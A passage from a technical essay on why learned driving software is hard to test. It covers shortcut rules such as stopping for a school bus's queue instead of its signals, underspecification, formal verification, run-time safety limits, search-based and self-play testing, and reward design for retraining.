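Nearly all recorded encounters look like the first two rows, so both rules fit the recordings about equally well and pass every test in which the signals and the queue appear together. The clearest way to tell the rules apart is to test the car near a bus with its signals on and no other cars around. A car using the queue rule then passes the bus as if the bus were parked, possibly just as a child crosses.

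When testers draw scenarios at random from real driving, their bound on the failure rate holds whichever rule the network learned. But a situation that is rare where they test may be common elsewhere. Suppose that in a busy city, one school bus in 500 has no other cars near it. In 1,000 random bus encounters, the car with the queue rule fails about twice and scores 99.8%, and engineers could easily attribute the two failures to chance. Then the company expands to a quiet suburb where half the buses are alone, and the same software fails at half of them. The test result was accurate for the city, but predicting the failures in the suburb would have required knowing which rule the network had learned.

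One extra test is enough if the tester already suspects the queue rule. But the network might instead have learned to respond to the yellow paint, children on the pavement, the time of day or a mixture of these. If each of k cues can be present or absent, there are 2ᵏ combinations, which is 16 for four cues and 1,048,576 for twenty.

The number of these tests the tester must run depends on what they can assume about the rule. If the car responds to exactly one of twenty cues, five tests will find it, because each can rule out about half of the remaining cues. If it stops only when every cue in some unknown group is present, twenty tests are enough, each leaving out one cue. But a network can combine cues in any way, such as stopping for the lights except when it is raining and the bus is partly hidden. Without an assumption about the form of the rule, any untested combination could be an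 exception, so the tester would have to run all 2ᵏ tests to identify the rule. Even those tests cover only the cues on the list, perhaps with one bus on one street.

### Evidence that training picks the substitute

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues showed that training often doesn't reliably find the right rule. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source. In one experiment, they trained 50 image classifiers on the same data and changed only the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. On the standard test, all 50 scored close to 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation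 rose to 2.4 points. A network's rank on the standard test was a poor predictor of its rank on the altered images.

None of these experiments involved driving. But if 50 training runs can differ this much, one run could plausibly produce the signal rule and another the queue rule, even with the same bus recordings and the same test score.

Sometimes the wrong rule scores better than the right one. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes how a network that imitates drivers can mistake an effect of the drivers' actions for their cause. In the paper's example, a network is trained on video that includes the dashboard, where an indicator comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the indicator is on. It predicts the recorded braking very well, but on the road the indicator stays off until the network brakes, so nothing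 prompts it to start braking.

They also pointed to an earlier simulator experiment in which one network received the car's recent path as an extra input and another didn't. The network with the extra input better predicted held-out human driving, but it averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other. A developer who chose between them by their scores on recordings would have picked the one that crashed more. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses a common form of this problem, in which the network mostly repeats the previous action.

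De Haan and colleagues also avoided trying every combination of cues. They trained a network that could run with any set of cues switched off. They then tested it with some of these sets, either in the simulator or against an expert's answers, and used linear regression to estimate how much each cue helped. This took far fewer expert answers than a standard method. But it requires someone to separate the scene into cues first, and the regression assumes that the cues' effects roughly add up.

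These results are several years old, and driving models have changed a great deal since. More recent evidence is mixed, but substitutes still turn up in models with excellent scores. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) examines a planner that had the best score of any learned planner in its comparison on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator. The planner receives the exact positions of other road users and obstacles, so it cannot fail by overlooking them in an image. It had learned to steer round roadworks, but it responded to the cones rather than the blocked lane. When the researchers moved the roadworks to the opposite lane, it still swerved. When they removed the cones and left the large warning sign in its path, it did not react.

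The planner also used the car's angle as a sign that the road was clear. It was trained on demonstrations from a rule-based expert that pulled out to overtake only when nobody was coming. When the researchers rotated the car by 10 to 15 degrees with traffic approaching, the planner's predicted speed jumped to that of normal driving. This is very similar to the queue rule, since a turned car and a clear road nearly always occurred together in the training data.

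In their follow-up, *Fail2Drive* (2026), Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz ran pairs of routes that differed in a single respect. Without the cones, the same planner's score at roadworks fell from 100 to 0. Another model, which uses a camera and a laser scanner, relied on the warning sign, and its score fell from 33 to 0 without it. But when the researchers covered parts of stop signs with snow or stickers, three of the four models they examined closely still stopped correctly.

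A network can also detect a hazard without acting on it. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested Alpamayo-1.5, a model that takes in camera images, writes out its reasoning and plans a path. The simulated scenes it compared differed only in whether there was an obstacle in the lane. A simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the model's internal image data whether the obstacle was there, yet 58% of the planned paths ran into it. The distance the model planned to drive depended mainly on its own recent speed. Recordings of ordinary driving would hardly reveal this, because people rarely drive at speed towards something stationary. Testing only whether the network could detect a school bus would therefore have shown little about whether the car would stop.

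*Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports a related weakness in vision-language models. When researchers gave the models a false speed for the car, their answers tended to follow that figure, even when the video contradicted it.

Other studies suggest that learned drivers do respond to the right things most of the time. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that objects that could physically affect the car had, on average, 9.5 times as much influence on one planner's path as objects that could not. In single frames, though, an irrelevant object sometimes shifted the path as much as a relevant one. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested another model with no camera images. The model's error in predicting recorded paths rose by only 7%, while its safety score in closed-loop tests fell by 15%,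 so the closed-loop tests were better at showing that the images mattered. But the model crashed in 77% of runs even with the images, which left its safety score little room to fall.

Some tests let a planner score well without any view of current traffic. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, replaced a planner's camera input with stored data from earlier drives past the same place. On the NAVSIM benchmark, the planner without cameras scored 91.1, against 93.7 with cameras and 94.8 for human drivers. NAVSIM scores a plan over only four seconds, and the planner also receives data on how the car was moving at the start. If the car was already braking for a red light, the planner could combine that with stored data about a crossing ahead and continue to brake. Replacing the cameras with stored data worked much less well on Bench2Drive, which uses longer routes and closed-loop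 tests.

Engineers can try to train models not to rely on such substitutes. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, adjust for the driving context during training and report that their model handles biased data better. A method in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025), also meant to reduce causal confusion, reached a 48.6% success rate on Bench2Drive, higher than the methods it was compared with, but still failed on about half the routes. Removing a misleading cue can also cause errors. PlanT 2.0 leaves the car's current speed out of its inputs because including it made causal confusion worse. Without that input, the planner can't detect that the car has already slowed for a pedestrian, and it may speed up again.

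A better score doesn't show that the software has stopped relying on a shortcut. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) describes shortcut learning as an open problem in end-to-end driving and notes that standard driving metrics cannot show whether gains from adding language models come from causal reasoning or new shortcuts.

### Tests with no agreed right answer

The two rules also produce different behavior in the table's last row, where the signals are off and other cars are still waiting, but this case makes a poor test. A car that waits there may be following the queue rule, or it may be sensibly cautious in case the other drivers have noticed a child. A reasonable test would have to accept both waiting and driving on slowly, so both rules would pass.

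Traffic law often leaves this kind of question open. In *Validating Behavioral Requirements, Conditions, and Rules of Autonomous Systems with Scenario-Based Testing*, Schallau and Naujokat (2022) cite a German rule against impeding traffic by driving too slowly "without good reason", which they consider too vague to check automatically. They write requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, and have added a way to require that something hold for a given fraction of the time. This lets them express a requirement such as "nearly always keeps up with traffic", but someone still has to choose the fraction and list the good reasons.

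A test oracle that checks only outcomes can also pass a car for the wrong reason, because a model can score better on safety when its visual input is degraded. Cercola and colleagues fed another driving model the same video frame over and over. Its planned paths became too short to reach the obstacle, so none of them hit it. When He and colleagues cut the image data into blocks and shuffled them, their model's safety score rose by 8%, possibly because it drove more cautiously.

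### Test sets that developers have used too often

A fixed test set loses value even if developers never train on it. Suppose a team builds 100 versions of its software, each with a true success rate of 90%, and runs them all on the same 200 scenarios. If their failures are unrelated, chance alone will give the best version a score of about 95%. The team releases that version and reports 95%, but its expected score on 200 new scenarios is still 90%.

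Passing a test reveals even less about which rule a model learned when the model has trained on the test conditions. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) describes Bench2Drive as more of a "training" benchmark because models train in the same towns where they are tested. When Gerstenecker and colleagues left the test town out of PlanT 2.0's training data, the model's score on CARLA's official validation routes fell from 28.6 to 13.4. Some of that drop may have been due to less varied training data.

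The planner PlanT 2.0 had learned to recognise one test scenario, in which a parked car pulls out in front of the planner's car. The parked cars are arranged in a way that occurs nowhere else in the simulator, and the planner begins to brake before any of them moves. But the simulator times the parked car's move by the planner's speed, so braking early delays that move. The planner then gets close to a parked car that still hasn't moved, which never happened in training, and accelerates into a collision.

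The same could happen with the bus. Once engineers have trained the network on the lone-bus test, they need new streets, buses and light conditions to find out whether it has learned the signal rule. Keeping the test set secret helps for a while, but developers learn something from every score.

### Rules that engineers can read

If training produces a decision tree or program code, engineers can read it. A reviewer can see without running a test that code is wrong if it makes the car stop because other cars have stopped. Equivalence classes become useful again, and the 2ᵏ combinations no longer matter much, because the cues the software uses are written in the code. For the part of the software that can take this form, reading the code is about as good a solution as one could hope for.

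But the code depends on an input such as "bus lights flashing", which normally comes from a neural network. If that network learned to report flashing lights whenever it detects a yellow bus with a queue behind it, the car will follow the queue rule even though the readable code contains the signal rule. A network that did learn to detect the lights can still make mistakes. If it misses the lights on one bus in 1,000, the car will drive past about one stopped bus in 1,000, however carefully engineers have reviewed the code.

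When the policy is itself a neural network, engineers can try to extract rules from it. In InfoQ's *Validation of Autonomous Systems*, Christof Ebert and Michael Weyrich propose deriving rules from the system's behaviour in tests and comparing them with target rules taken from laws and expert knowledge. They concede the extracted rules are fuzzy and typically hard to understand. Also, if the signal rule and the queue rule agree in every test, no method that looks only at behaviour in those tests can tell which one the policy learned.

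The written reasoning that some models produce does not reliably show which rule they learned. In one experiment, Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane. The share of written explanations that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned driving distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

Guo and colleagues examine the planner's internal data instead. Their program removes one detected object at a time from that data and measures how much the planned path changes. It flags any object that has a large influence on the path but could not physically affect the car. This works well for detecting a planner that slows down for a particular building. It would probably miss the queue rule, because the program never flags objects that are clearly physically relevant, such as stopped cars in the lane ahead.

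### Proofs about neural networks

Formal verification checks a whole set of inputs at once. An engineer defines the set and a condition that the output must meet. A program then proves that the condition holds for every input in the set, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time. If the set includes every distance from 17.5 to 25 metres, a proof rules out a failure at 21 metres, which tests at only 17.5 and 25 would miss.

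In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved properties of this kind for experimental networks that advise drones how to avoid other aircraft. Each network had 300 units and only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the two speeds. They proved, for example, that within certain input ranges the network would never output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. The computing time for such proofs can grow exponentially with the number of units, but the tools have improved. By 2022, an annual competition for them included tasks on an image classifier with 138 million weights.

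Size may therefore be the smaller obstacle for driving. To prove that a car stops for every school bus with its signals on, engineers would need a mathematical definition of all camera images that show one, and nobody knows how to write that down. Instead, they usually define the set as one photograph plus every version of it in which no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Suppose a tool could prove, for a driving network of any size, that the car stops for every such version of a photograph of a bus and a queue. The proof would rule out failures caused by slight camera noise, but a network with the queue rule would also pass, because the queue is in every image.

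Verification is more useful if the planner receives a list of objects instead of images. Engineers can then define the input set as signals on, between 0 and 20 stopped cars, and any distance up to 100 metres. If the planner has learned the queue rule, the verification program should soon find a counterexample, a bus with its signals on and no stopped cars, even if nobody suspected that rule. A proof for this set would show that the planner stops whenever its input lists the signals as on, but not that the input is correct.

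### Limits that apply while the car drives

A run-time safety limit doesn't require anyone to know which rule the network learned. It checks each planned action and overrides those that are unsafe. The best-known proposal is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published in 2017. Its central formula gives the minimum distance to a vehicle in front:

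d = v × t + ½ × a × t² + (v + a × t)²/(2b) − w²/(2c)

Here v is the car's speed, t is its response time, a is its maximum acceleration during that time, and b is the minimum braking it will apply. For the vehicle in front, w is its speed and c is its maximum braking. If that vehicle is a stopped bus, w is zero. At 14 m/s (50 km/h), with a response time of half a second, acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 4 m/s², the minimum distance is about 35 metres. If the car comes closer than that without braking, the limit takes over.

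This would keep a car with the queue rule from running into the back of the bus, but the car could still steer round the bus while keeping a safe distance from every vehicle. RSS also calls for caution where the view is blocked, which should slow the car beside the bus. To make the car wait, engineers would have to bring back the hand-written rule as a separate limit that forbids passing a school bus with its signals on. With that limit in place, it matters much less whether the network learned the signal rule or the queue rule, as long as the limit receives correct information.

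Cercola and colleagues measured how much depends on that information. Without retraining Alpamayo-1.5, they added a constraint that steers its planned path towards a stop before an obstacle. At simulated sites they had not used to develop their obstacle detectors, 65% of the original paths ran into the obstacle, compared with 6% when they supplied its exact position. In a closed-loop test with a car that stopped ahead, collisions fell from 13 in 24 runs to none when the constraint was on throughout.

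When the constraint had to rely on the model's own image data, the results depended on how the researchers extracted the obstacle's position. With a simple method, 28.6% of paths still ran into the obstacle, and with a better one, 11.7% did. These results did not carry over to a second simulator with a different visual style, where the original detector could no longer tell scenes with a hazard from scenes without one. After the researchers refitted it, the detector could tell a vehicle from an empty road but had more trouble telling a stopped vehicle from one driving ahead. If the constraint can't make this distinction, the car will either brake for ordinary traffic or fail to brake for a stopped bus.

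Radar and laser scanners can help with part of this. They measure distance without relying on the camera software, so they are well suited to enforcing a minimum gap. But a laser scanner can't recognise the state of a traffic light, as Utesch and colleagues note. The flashing lights on a bus pose the same problem, so the limit that matters most for the school bus would still depend on a camera and a trained network. Testers would have to find out which cues that network uses.

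## What simulation experiments find in learned drivers

Testers who can't read a rule from a network's weights can still put the software in difficult situations and see what it does. In a simulator, they can do this thousands of times without endangering anyone. But a simulated crash is evidence against the software only if a competent driver could have avoided it, and a pass means little if the car would have avoided a crash without reacting to anything.

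### Tests with a known way out

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) uses only tests that the car could pass. In a typical one, the tested car comes from a side road and has to give way. Another car approaches on the main road at the speed limit, and a third is stopped just past the point where the two routes meet. The tested car can wait, or cross quickly and stop behind the third car. Li and colleagues measure how well the tested car accelerates and brakes, so they can work out beforehand when crossing is possible.

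Suppose the tested car is 20 metres from the meeting point, is moving at 5 m/s, and can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 5 m/s². (These numbers are illustrative and ignore the length of the cars.) If it accelerates all the way, it reaches the meeting point after 2.6 seconds and then needs 10.5 metres to stop. With a speed limit of 14 m/s on the main road, crossing is safe only if the approaching car starts at least 37 metres away and the stationary car is at least 10.5 metres past the meeting point. Otherwise the tested car has to wait, which it can easily do because it needs only 2.5 metres to stop from 5 m/s.

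If the approaching car starts more than 56 metres away, the tested car can keep to 5 m/s and still get there first, so it would pass the test even if its software had failed to detect the other car. The tests that show whether the software can judge a gap are therefore those that start the other car between 37 and 56 metres away. Tests that start it just under 37 metres away show whether the software waits when it should.

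### Rationality and determinacy

A tester can't run every distance in that range. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) name two properties that would let the tester skip most of them. An autopilot is rational if passing a hard test means it also passes every easier version. If it crosses safely with the other car 40 metres away, it should also cross safely at 50. An autopilot is determinate if passing a test from the start means it would also pass from any point along the way. If it brakes safely from 30 m/s, it should also brake safely in a new test that begins where it had slowed to 27.5 m/s.

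Li and colleagues checked eight open autopilots for both properties. Apollo, Autoware and the built-in autopilots of the CARLA and LGSVL simulators consist of separate modules. The other four, InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive, are end-to-end research models that newer ones have since outperformed.

Most of the eight autopilots did badly even before their rationality was considered. At intersections with yield signs, seven failed in 47.5% to 71.5% of the tests, typically because they set off with too little time to cross. LMDrive failed whatever the distances were. The end-to-end models did somewhat worse than the modular ones at these intersections. At merges, though, rates for the same kind of failure were 2.5% to 9.5% for the end-to-end models and 0.8% to 31.5% for the modular ones.

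The end-to-end models and the modular autopilots differed more clearly in rationality. All four end-to-end models sometimes failed a test after passing a harder one, in 1.7% to 7.3% of the tests for the scenario types where this happened. Apollo was the only modular autopilot that did this, in 3.9% of its lane-change tests. These rates are fairly low, but a tester who assumes that a system that passes a hard test will pass easier ones would have skipped the tests that revealed these failures.

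Harmless changes to a scene can also alter what a model does. LMDrive merged safely ahead of a car 35 metres away. When Li and colleagues added a second car behind that one, at 45 metres, LMDrive waited for both to pass. Waiting was safe, but a tester could not have predicted it from the first result.

None of the eight autopilots was determinate when accelerating, and only LGSVL's was when braking. In one test, CARLA's autopilot started at 5 m/s and crossed ahead of the other car. When Li and colleagues started a new test from a moment partway through that run, with the same positions and speeds, the autopilot accelerated less and crashed. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop when a test began at 27.5 m/s than when it had slowed to that speed from 30 m/s. Some of that difference may arise because the software had only just started and still had to react to the obstacle. Machine learning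 isn't the cause of CARLA's result, because its autopilot follows hand-written rules.

Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can obtain strong enough guarantees for autopilots that lack these properties. This is true of guarantees based on a few hard cases. The 3/n bound from random tests doesn't depend on either property, but using it to show the failure rate they have in mind, about one in 100 million hours, would take 300 million hours of driving without a failure.

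### How a search for failures works

Search-based testing looks for failures without assuming the hardest cases are known in advance. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) applied it to version 7.0 of Apollo, the open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo's planner sorts traffic situations into 14 "scenes", such as following a lane or waiting at a stop sign, and runs different code in each.

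Kim and colleagues began the search by reading the planner's code and listing 80 possible changes from one scene to another, including staying in the same scene. They kept the 30 they could test and combined these with the behaviour of one other vehicle, which might cut in from the left or brake in front. This produced 712 starting scenarios.

The simulator then runs each scenario with Apollo driving. The program records a hazard if the car hits something, stands still for too long, or fails to complete its trip or an emergency manoeuvre.

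Every run also gets a score, whether or not there was a hazard. The score combines the average distance to the other vehicle, the car's distance from the centre of the lane and the angle between the car and the lane. If the program recorded only passes and failures, a near-miss would count the same as an uneventful drive, and the search would have nothing to guide it towards failures.

Finally, the program keeps the best-scoring scenarios and mutates them by randomly changing the other vehicle's position, manoeuvre or starting speed, then runs the new versions. Over many rounds, a near-miss can turn into a collision.

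In 20,635 tests, the program recorded 520 hazards, which Kim and colleagues traced to 15 causes. At most 113 were collisions. In most of the others, the car stopped and never moved on, or could not complete an emergency stop or pull over. In a separate comparison that gave each method nine hours, SafePlanner found ten distinct faults, while random testing found four, all in the first three hours.

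One of the faults depended on a very specific sequence of events. Apollo stops at a stop sign by placing an imaginary wall on the road, and only the code for the stop-sign scene can remove it. In one test, a lane change failed and Apollo recalculated its route just after the front of the car had crossed the stop line. The planner then classified the situation as ordinary lane following, so the wall stayed and the car never moved again. A tester could run many stop-sign scenarios without producing that sequence.

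SafePlanner works this well partly because people wrote Apollo's planner and can read its structure. A similar search can run on a neural network, since the simulator needs only the network's actions. But Kim and colleagues used the planner's error messages and decisions to reduce 520 hazards to 15 causes. A network that maps camera images to steering doesn't provide comparable information, so its developers could have no obvious way to group the hazards they find.

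### Training the other drivers to cause trouble

Adversarial testing controls the other vehicles with a policy designed to create dangerous encounters. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues trained such vehicles with a method they called dense reinforcement learning. To overcome the curse of rarity, they removed the moments when nothing dangerous could happen and trained the network on the remaining ones, joined together. They reported that the trained vehicles made safety evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

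Their method also uses importance sampling to correct for the extra danger in its tests, so it can estimate the natural crash rate. The Michigan group has since made tests of this kind part of a proposed safety assessment for driverless cars. SafePlanner makes no such correction, so its 520 hazards in 20,635 tests can't be used to estimate how often Apollo would fail on the road.

Even a carefully written scenario can fail to produce the encounter it was meant to test. If the tested car approaches a left turn more slowly than the tester expected, the oncoming vehicle has already gone by, and the car passes the test without meeting it. Rong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, measured this for six types of scenario and two simple rule-based drivers. Fixed scripts produced the intended encounter in an average of 1.7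 out of three runs, and for cut-ins in only one out of three. Their program, which keeps adjusting the other vehicles during the test, produced it every time.

These numbers are small, and neither driver was learned. But the result suggests that a company should report its pass rate together with how often the planned encounter happened. Rong and colleagues' program makes such adjustments to steer the other vehicle towards a collision, and the more closely it follows the tested car's moves, the less it resembles an ordinary driver who has misjudged a gap.

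### What coverage measures count

Scenario coverage is also supposed to show which situations testers have left out, but the result depends on what they count. Kim and colleagues measured code coverage, and their tests ran 84% of the functions and 63% of the decisions in the parts of Apollo they targeted. Code coverage is a very poor guide to how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, since almost any camera image runs nearly all of the network's code.

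*SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) counts traffic conflicts, starting from a list of 95 types from a large American study of ordinary drivers. The types range from rear-end conflicts to vehicles that turn across another's path. People label some recorded clips by hand, and a vision-language model learns from those labels and labels many more clips. A much smaller model then learns to predict the labels from data that the car's perception software has already computed. This smaller model can list the conflicts in a set of drives with little computation, although the vision-language model's mistakes can carry over into the list.

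Yildiz and colleagues also describe measures based more closely on physics or mathematics. PhysCov uses the car's motion and sensor readings to estimate the region that matters to the car at each moment. GUARD uses a statistical model to divide a scenario's parameter ranges, instead of the fixed grid in the cut-in example.

There is little evidence on whether tests with higher coverage find more failures. The closest is a comparison by Kim and colleagues, who found 30% fewer distinct faults when they kept the search but replaced their systematic starting scenarios with random ones. Spreading tests across the planner's scenes therefore seems to help, but the researchers did not check whether the coverage figure itself predicted the number of faults.

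Coverage measures are probably most useful for exposing obvious gaps. Li and colleagues point out that CARLA's ten built-in maps contain only two roundabouts, so a tester who picks routes at random will rarely see one. A measure that lists roundabouts would expose this gap. But a coverage measure would reveal that a car had learned the queue rule for school buses only if someone had thought to list a bus with no other cars around.

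Counting failures can also mislead. The search tool DoppelTest produced 52 crashes in 330 scenarios, but according to Li and colleagues, only four were distinct. The other 48 repeated those four with changes that should not have mattered to the tested car.

### Rules that emerge from self-play

Self-play is the clearest case of software learning rules that nobody wrote and no human driver demonstrated. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a policy at Apple for 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving. This took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Their simulator, Gigaflow, puts up to 150 road users in each world, and the same network controls all of them.

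The score rewards each road user for reaching its goal and penalises collisions, red-light violations and harsh driving, among other things. The weights vary between road users, so some drivers are cautious and others readily run red lights. Drivers don't receive each other's weights as input, so the policy has to handle all kinds of drivers.

The score does not describe how to merge when an accident blocks all lanes but one. Early in training, the cars avoided one another, but only those already on the right got past the accident. After about 90 million kilometres, all of them merged reliably. The policy also learned to turn round in several moves, and to circle the block when traffic made such a turn impractical.

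The finished policy beat the best specialised software on three benchmarks (CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax) without training on any of them. It had 15 collisions in nuPlan's 1,118 scenarios and 187 in Waymax's 44,097. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined every collision and attributed all those in nuPlan to faulty starting positions, sensor noise or other road users. They counted only five of the Waymax collisions as both avoidable and the policy's fault. They had a reason to be lenient because they were judging their own policy, but they published videos of all the reported infractions, so others can check their judgements.

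The policy also drove more than three million kilometres between incidents in simulation, while American drivers have a police-reported crash about every 829,000 kilometres. The difference is much less impressive than it looks, because every other driver in the simulation ran the same network with settings that put safety first.

### Drivers trained among their own copies

In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained driving policies by self-play and tested them in 1,000 busy scenarios from recorded traffic. A policy hardly ever caused a collision when the other cars were driven by copies of itself. When the other cars followed a simple rule-based model, its collision rate was about ten times as high, and training for up to 100 billion steps did not eliminate the difference.

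Gigaflow's policy did well among rule-based cars of a similar kind, which Distelzweig and colleagues attribute to its varied weights. Varied roads also help. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained on ten maps caused a collision in 42.8% of tests among rule-based traffic. The rate was 3.2% with 10,000 maps and 3.8% with 50,000, so the benefit had levelled off. With 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving reduced the rate from 28.9% to 16.8%. It therefore seems that developers can considerably reduce overfitting to copies. However, *DriveZero* (2026) reports that self-play has no consistent advantage over training one car among recorded and rule-based traffic.

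Distelzweig and colleagues also cast some doubt on the benchmarks. A planner that does little more than follow its lane and check for collisions scored 92 out of 100 on the most widely used set of nuPlan scenarios, so a high score there doesn't show that a driver can negotiate with others.

### Which traffic rules emerged

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to repeat the Gigaflow approach on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use the result. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, and the one they examined most closely had 57 years of driving experience, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. It scored far below Gigaflow's policy on CARLA. Their results are still valuable because they tested the traffic rules one at a time.

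Some rules had emerged almost perfectly. The car changed lanes in time in 127 of the 128 scenarios where it started in the wrong lane for a turn.

The simulated cars had not learned the rule about giving way, although a tester who only counted collisions would have missed this. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a yield line. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. Hiding the yield lines from the cars changed the outcome of only one encounter. The cars had learned to negotiate with each other and apparently made no use of the lines, which the score did not penalize them for ignoring. The same habit could cause crashes among people who expect to have priority on a main road.

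The red-light rule had a loophole. The simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane that enters the intersection, and penalises a car for touching the line. In about 16% of the 110 violations the researchers reviewed, the car avoided the penalty by moving into the oncoming lane and driving round the end of the line.

At pedestrian crossings, the car stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of cases. When the pedestrian was already walking across, the car usually passed behind them, but in 15% of cases it passed in front.

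### Crashes the tested car did not cause

Many simulated crashes say more about the other vehicles than about the software under test. Li and colleagues collected figures from several earlier studies:

| Source of the test scenarios | Crashes | Share not attributed to the tested car |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts, other cars at constant speed | 1,109 | 100% |
| AV-Fuzzer, a search tool | 192 | 79% |
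| DriveFuzz, a search tool | 31 | 32% |
| CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark | 104 | 24% |
| Other cars trained by reinforcement learning | 256 to 290 | 6% to 37% |

A company that counted all of these crashes as failures would badly overstate the danger, and might train its cars to brake for threats that almost never occur. But discarding every crash that someone else caused would also be a mistake, because good drivers avoid many of them. Li and colleagues guarantee that a safe response exists in their tests, but only by assuming that everyone else obeys the rules, and real drivers sometimes run red lights. A fair test of that situation needs to establish how early the tested car could have detected the other driver, and whether it could then have stopped in time.

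### From one simulator to another, and to the road

Neither Gigaflow's policy nor the Tartu policies drove a real car, so these experiments don't measure how much worse a learned driver does outside the simulator. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that claims about the physical world must wait until someone transfers such a policy to it.

In the Tartu experiment, policies trained in one simulator at first made no meaningful progress in another, CARLA, because they steered too much or too little. They made progress only after the researchers varied the strength of steering and acceleration by up to 10% during training. About 84% of the red-light violations the researchers reviewed came from the two simulators defining a violation differently. CARLA penalises a car that has crossed the stop line but has not fully entered the intersection when the light turns red, whereas the training simulator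 does not.

On a real road, a policy also has to interpret camera images and drive among humans. The Tartu policies received the exact positions of everything around them. Gigaflow added some noise and hid some objects, and the positions in nuPlan and Waymax come from real sensor data, but Gigaflow's policy never had to interpret an image. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) begins to address this by training a camera-based policy to copy one that receives exact positions. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies the difference between how human drivers and self-play policies behave as one of the main obstacles to using such policies on real roads.

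### Verdicts that change between runs

The same test can also give different results from one run to the next. Outcomes in CARLA depend on a random seed, so Sisask and colleagues ran every route three times. On one benchmark, one of their policies completed 52% of the route on average, with a spread of nine percentage points. The spread for Gigaflow's policy was one point, so better drivers may also be more consistent. Li and colleagues report that some autopilots pass a test and then fail it when the tester rotates the whole scene on the map without changing any distances or speeds.

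Suppose a car fails a certain cut-in 30% of the time. It has a 34% chance of passing three runs in a row, and a tester needs nine runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the old and new versions of the software both fail 30% of the time and each gets one run, there is a 21% chance that the old one passes and the new one fails. Engineers could easily blame the update for a difference due to chance.

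### The case for fixing failures of unknown frequency

Testers who use search tools can reply that a failure is worth finding even if nobody knows how often it would happen. If they can reproduce it and trace its cause, fixing it often takes less work than estimating its frequency. In one of SafePlanner's cases, Apollo would not plan a lane change because the centres of two lanes were 3.88 metres apart and its limit was 3.8. An engineer can correct that limit without knowing how many roads have such lanes.

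Kim and colleagues patched four of the 15 causes. The hazards disappeared, and they saw no side effects in later tests. This is good evidence for the reply, at least for faults of this kind. They left the other 11 unpatched. Ten of these needed either substantial new code or changes to the path optimiser that might have broken scenarios Apollo already handled. When there are many faults and each repair carries a risk, engineers have to decide which to fix first, and for that they need at least a rough idea of how often each fault would occur.

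A learned planner has no 3.8-metre limit to correct, so its engineers would normally have to retrain it on the failed scenarios.

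## What retraining experiments show about correcting errors

Suppose a robotaxi drives past a school bus that has its signals on and no other cars nearby. No child is crossing, so nobody gets hurt. Before the software can learn to stop there, a person or a program has to notice the error, find its cause, work out what the car should have done, and give that answer enough weight in training. The retrained network must then stop for other lone buses and still do everything else as well as before. Engineers have to check this on scenes it has not trained on. Programs can now do part of each step, but a mistake at any step can leave the error in place or add a new one.

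### Noticing the error

A simple program can detect collisions, hard braking or a car leaving the road. Driving past the lone bus involves none of these, so an automatic judge would have to recognise that the bus's signals were on. Suppose the car's software misses the signals on one bus in 1,000 and a separately developed judge misses them on one in 100. If their errors are unrelated, both miss the signals on only one bus in 100,000. If the judge uses the same perception model as the car, it may miss the signals on the same buses, so both miss them on one bus in 1,000. Shared errors are a serious concern at Waymo, where the driver and the Critic share one underlying model.

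In reinforcement learning, training can make an unpunished error more frequent. Suppose the car earns one point for the time it saves by passing the bus and loses 1,000 points for hitting a child, which happens on one pass in 10,000. The average loss is 0.1 points per pass, so passing the bus earns 0.9 points on average, and training favours it. Engineers can fix this by penalising the pass itself, but they have to define a pass carefully, or training may produce a policy that exploits a loophole like the one in the Tartu red-light rule.

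### Tracing it to the right cause

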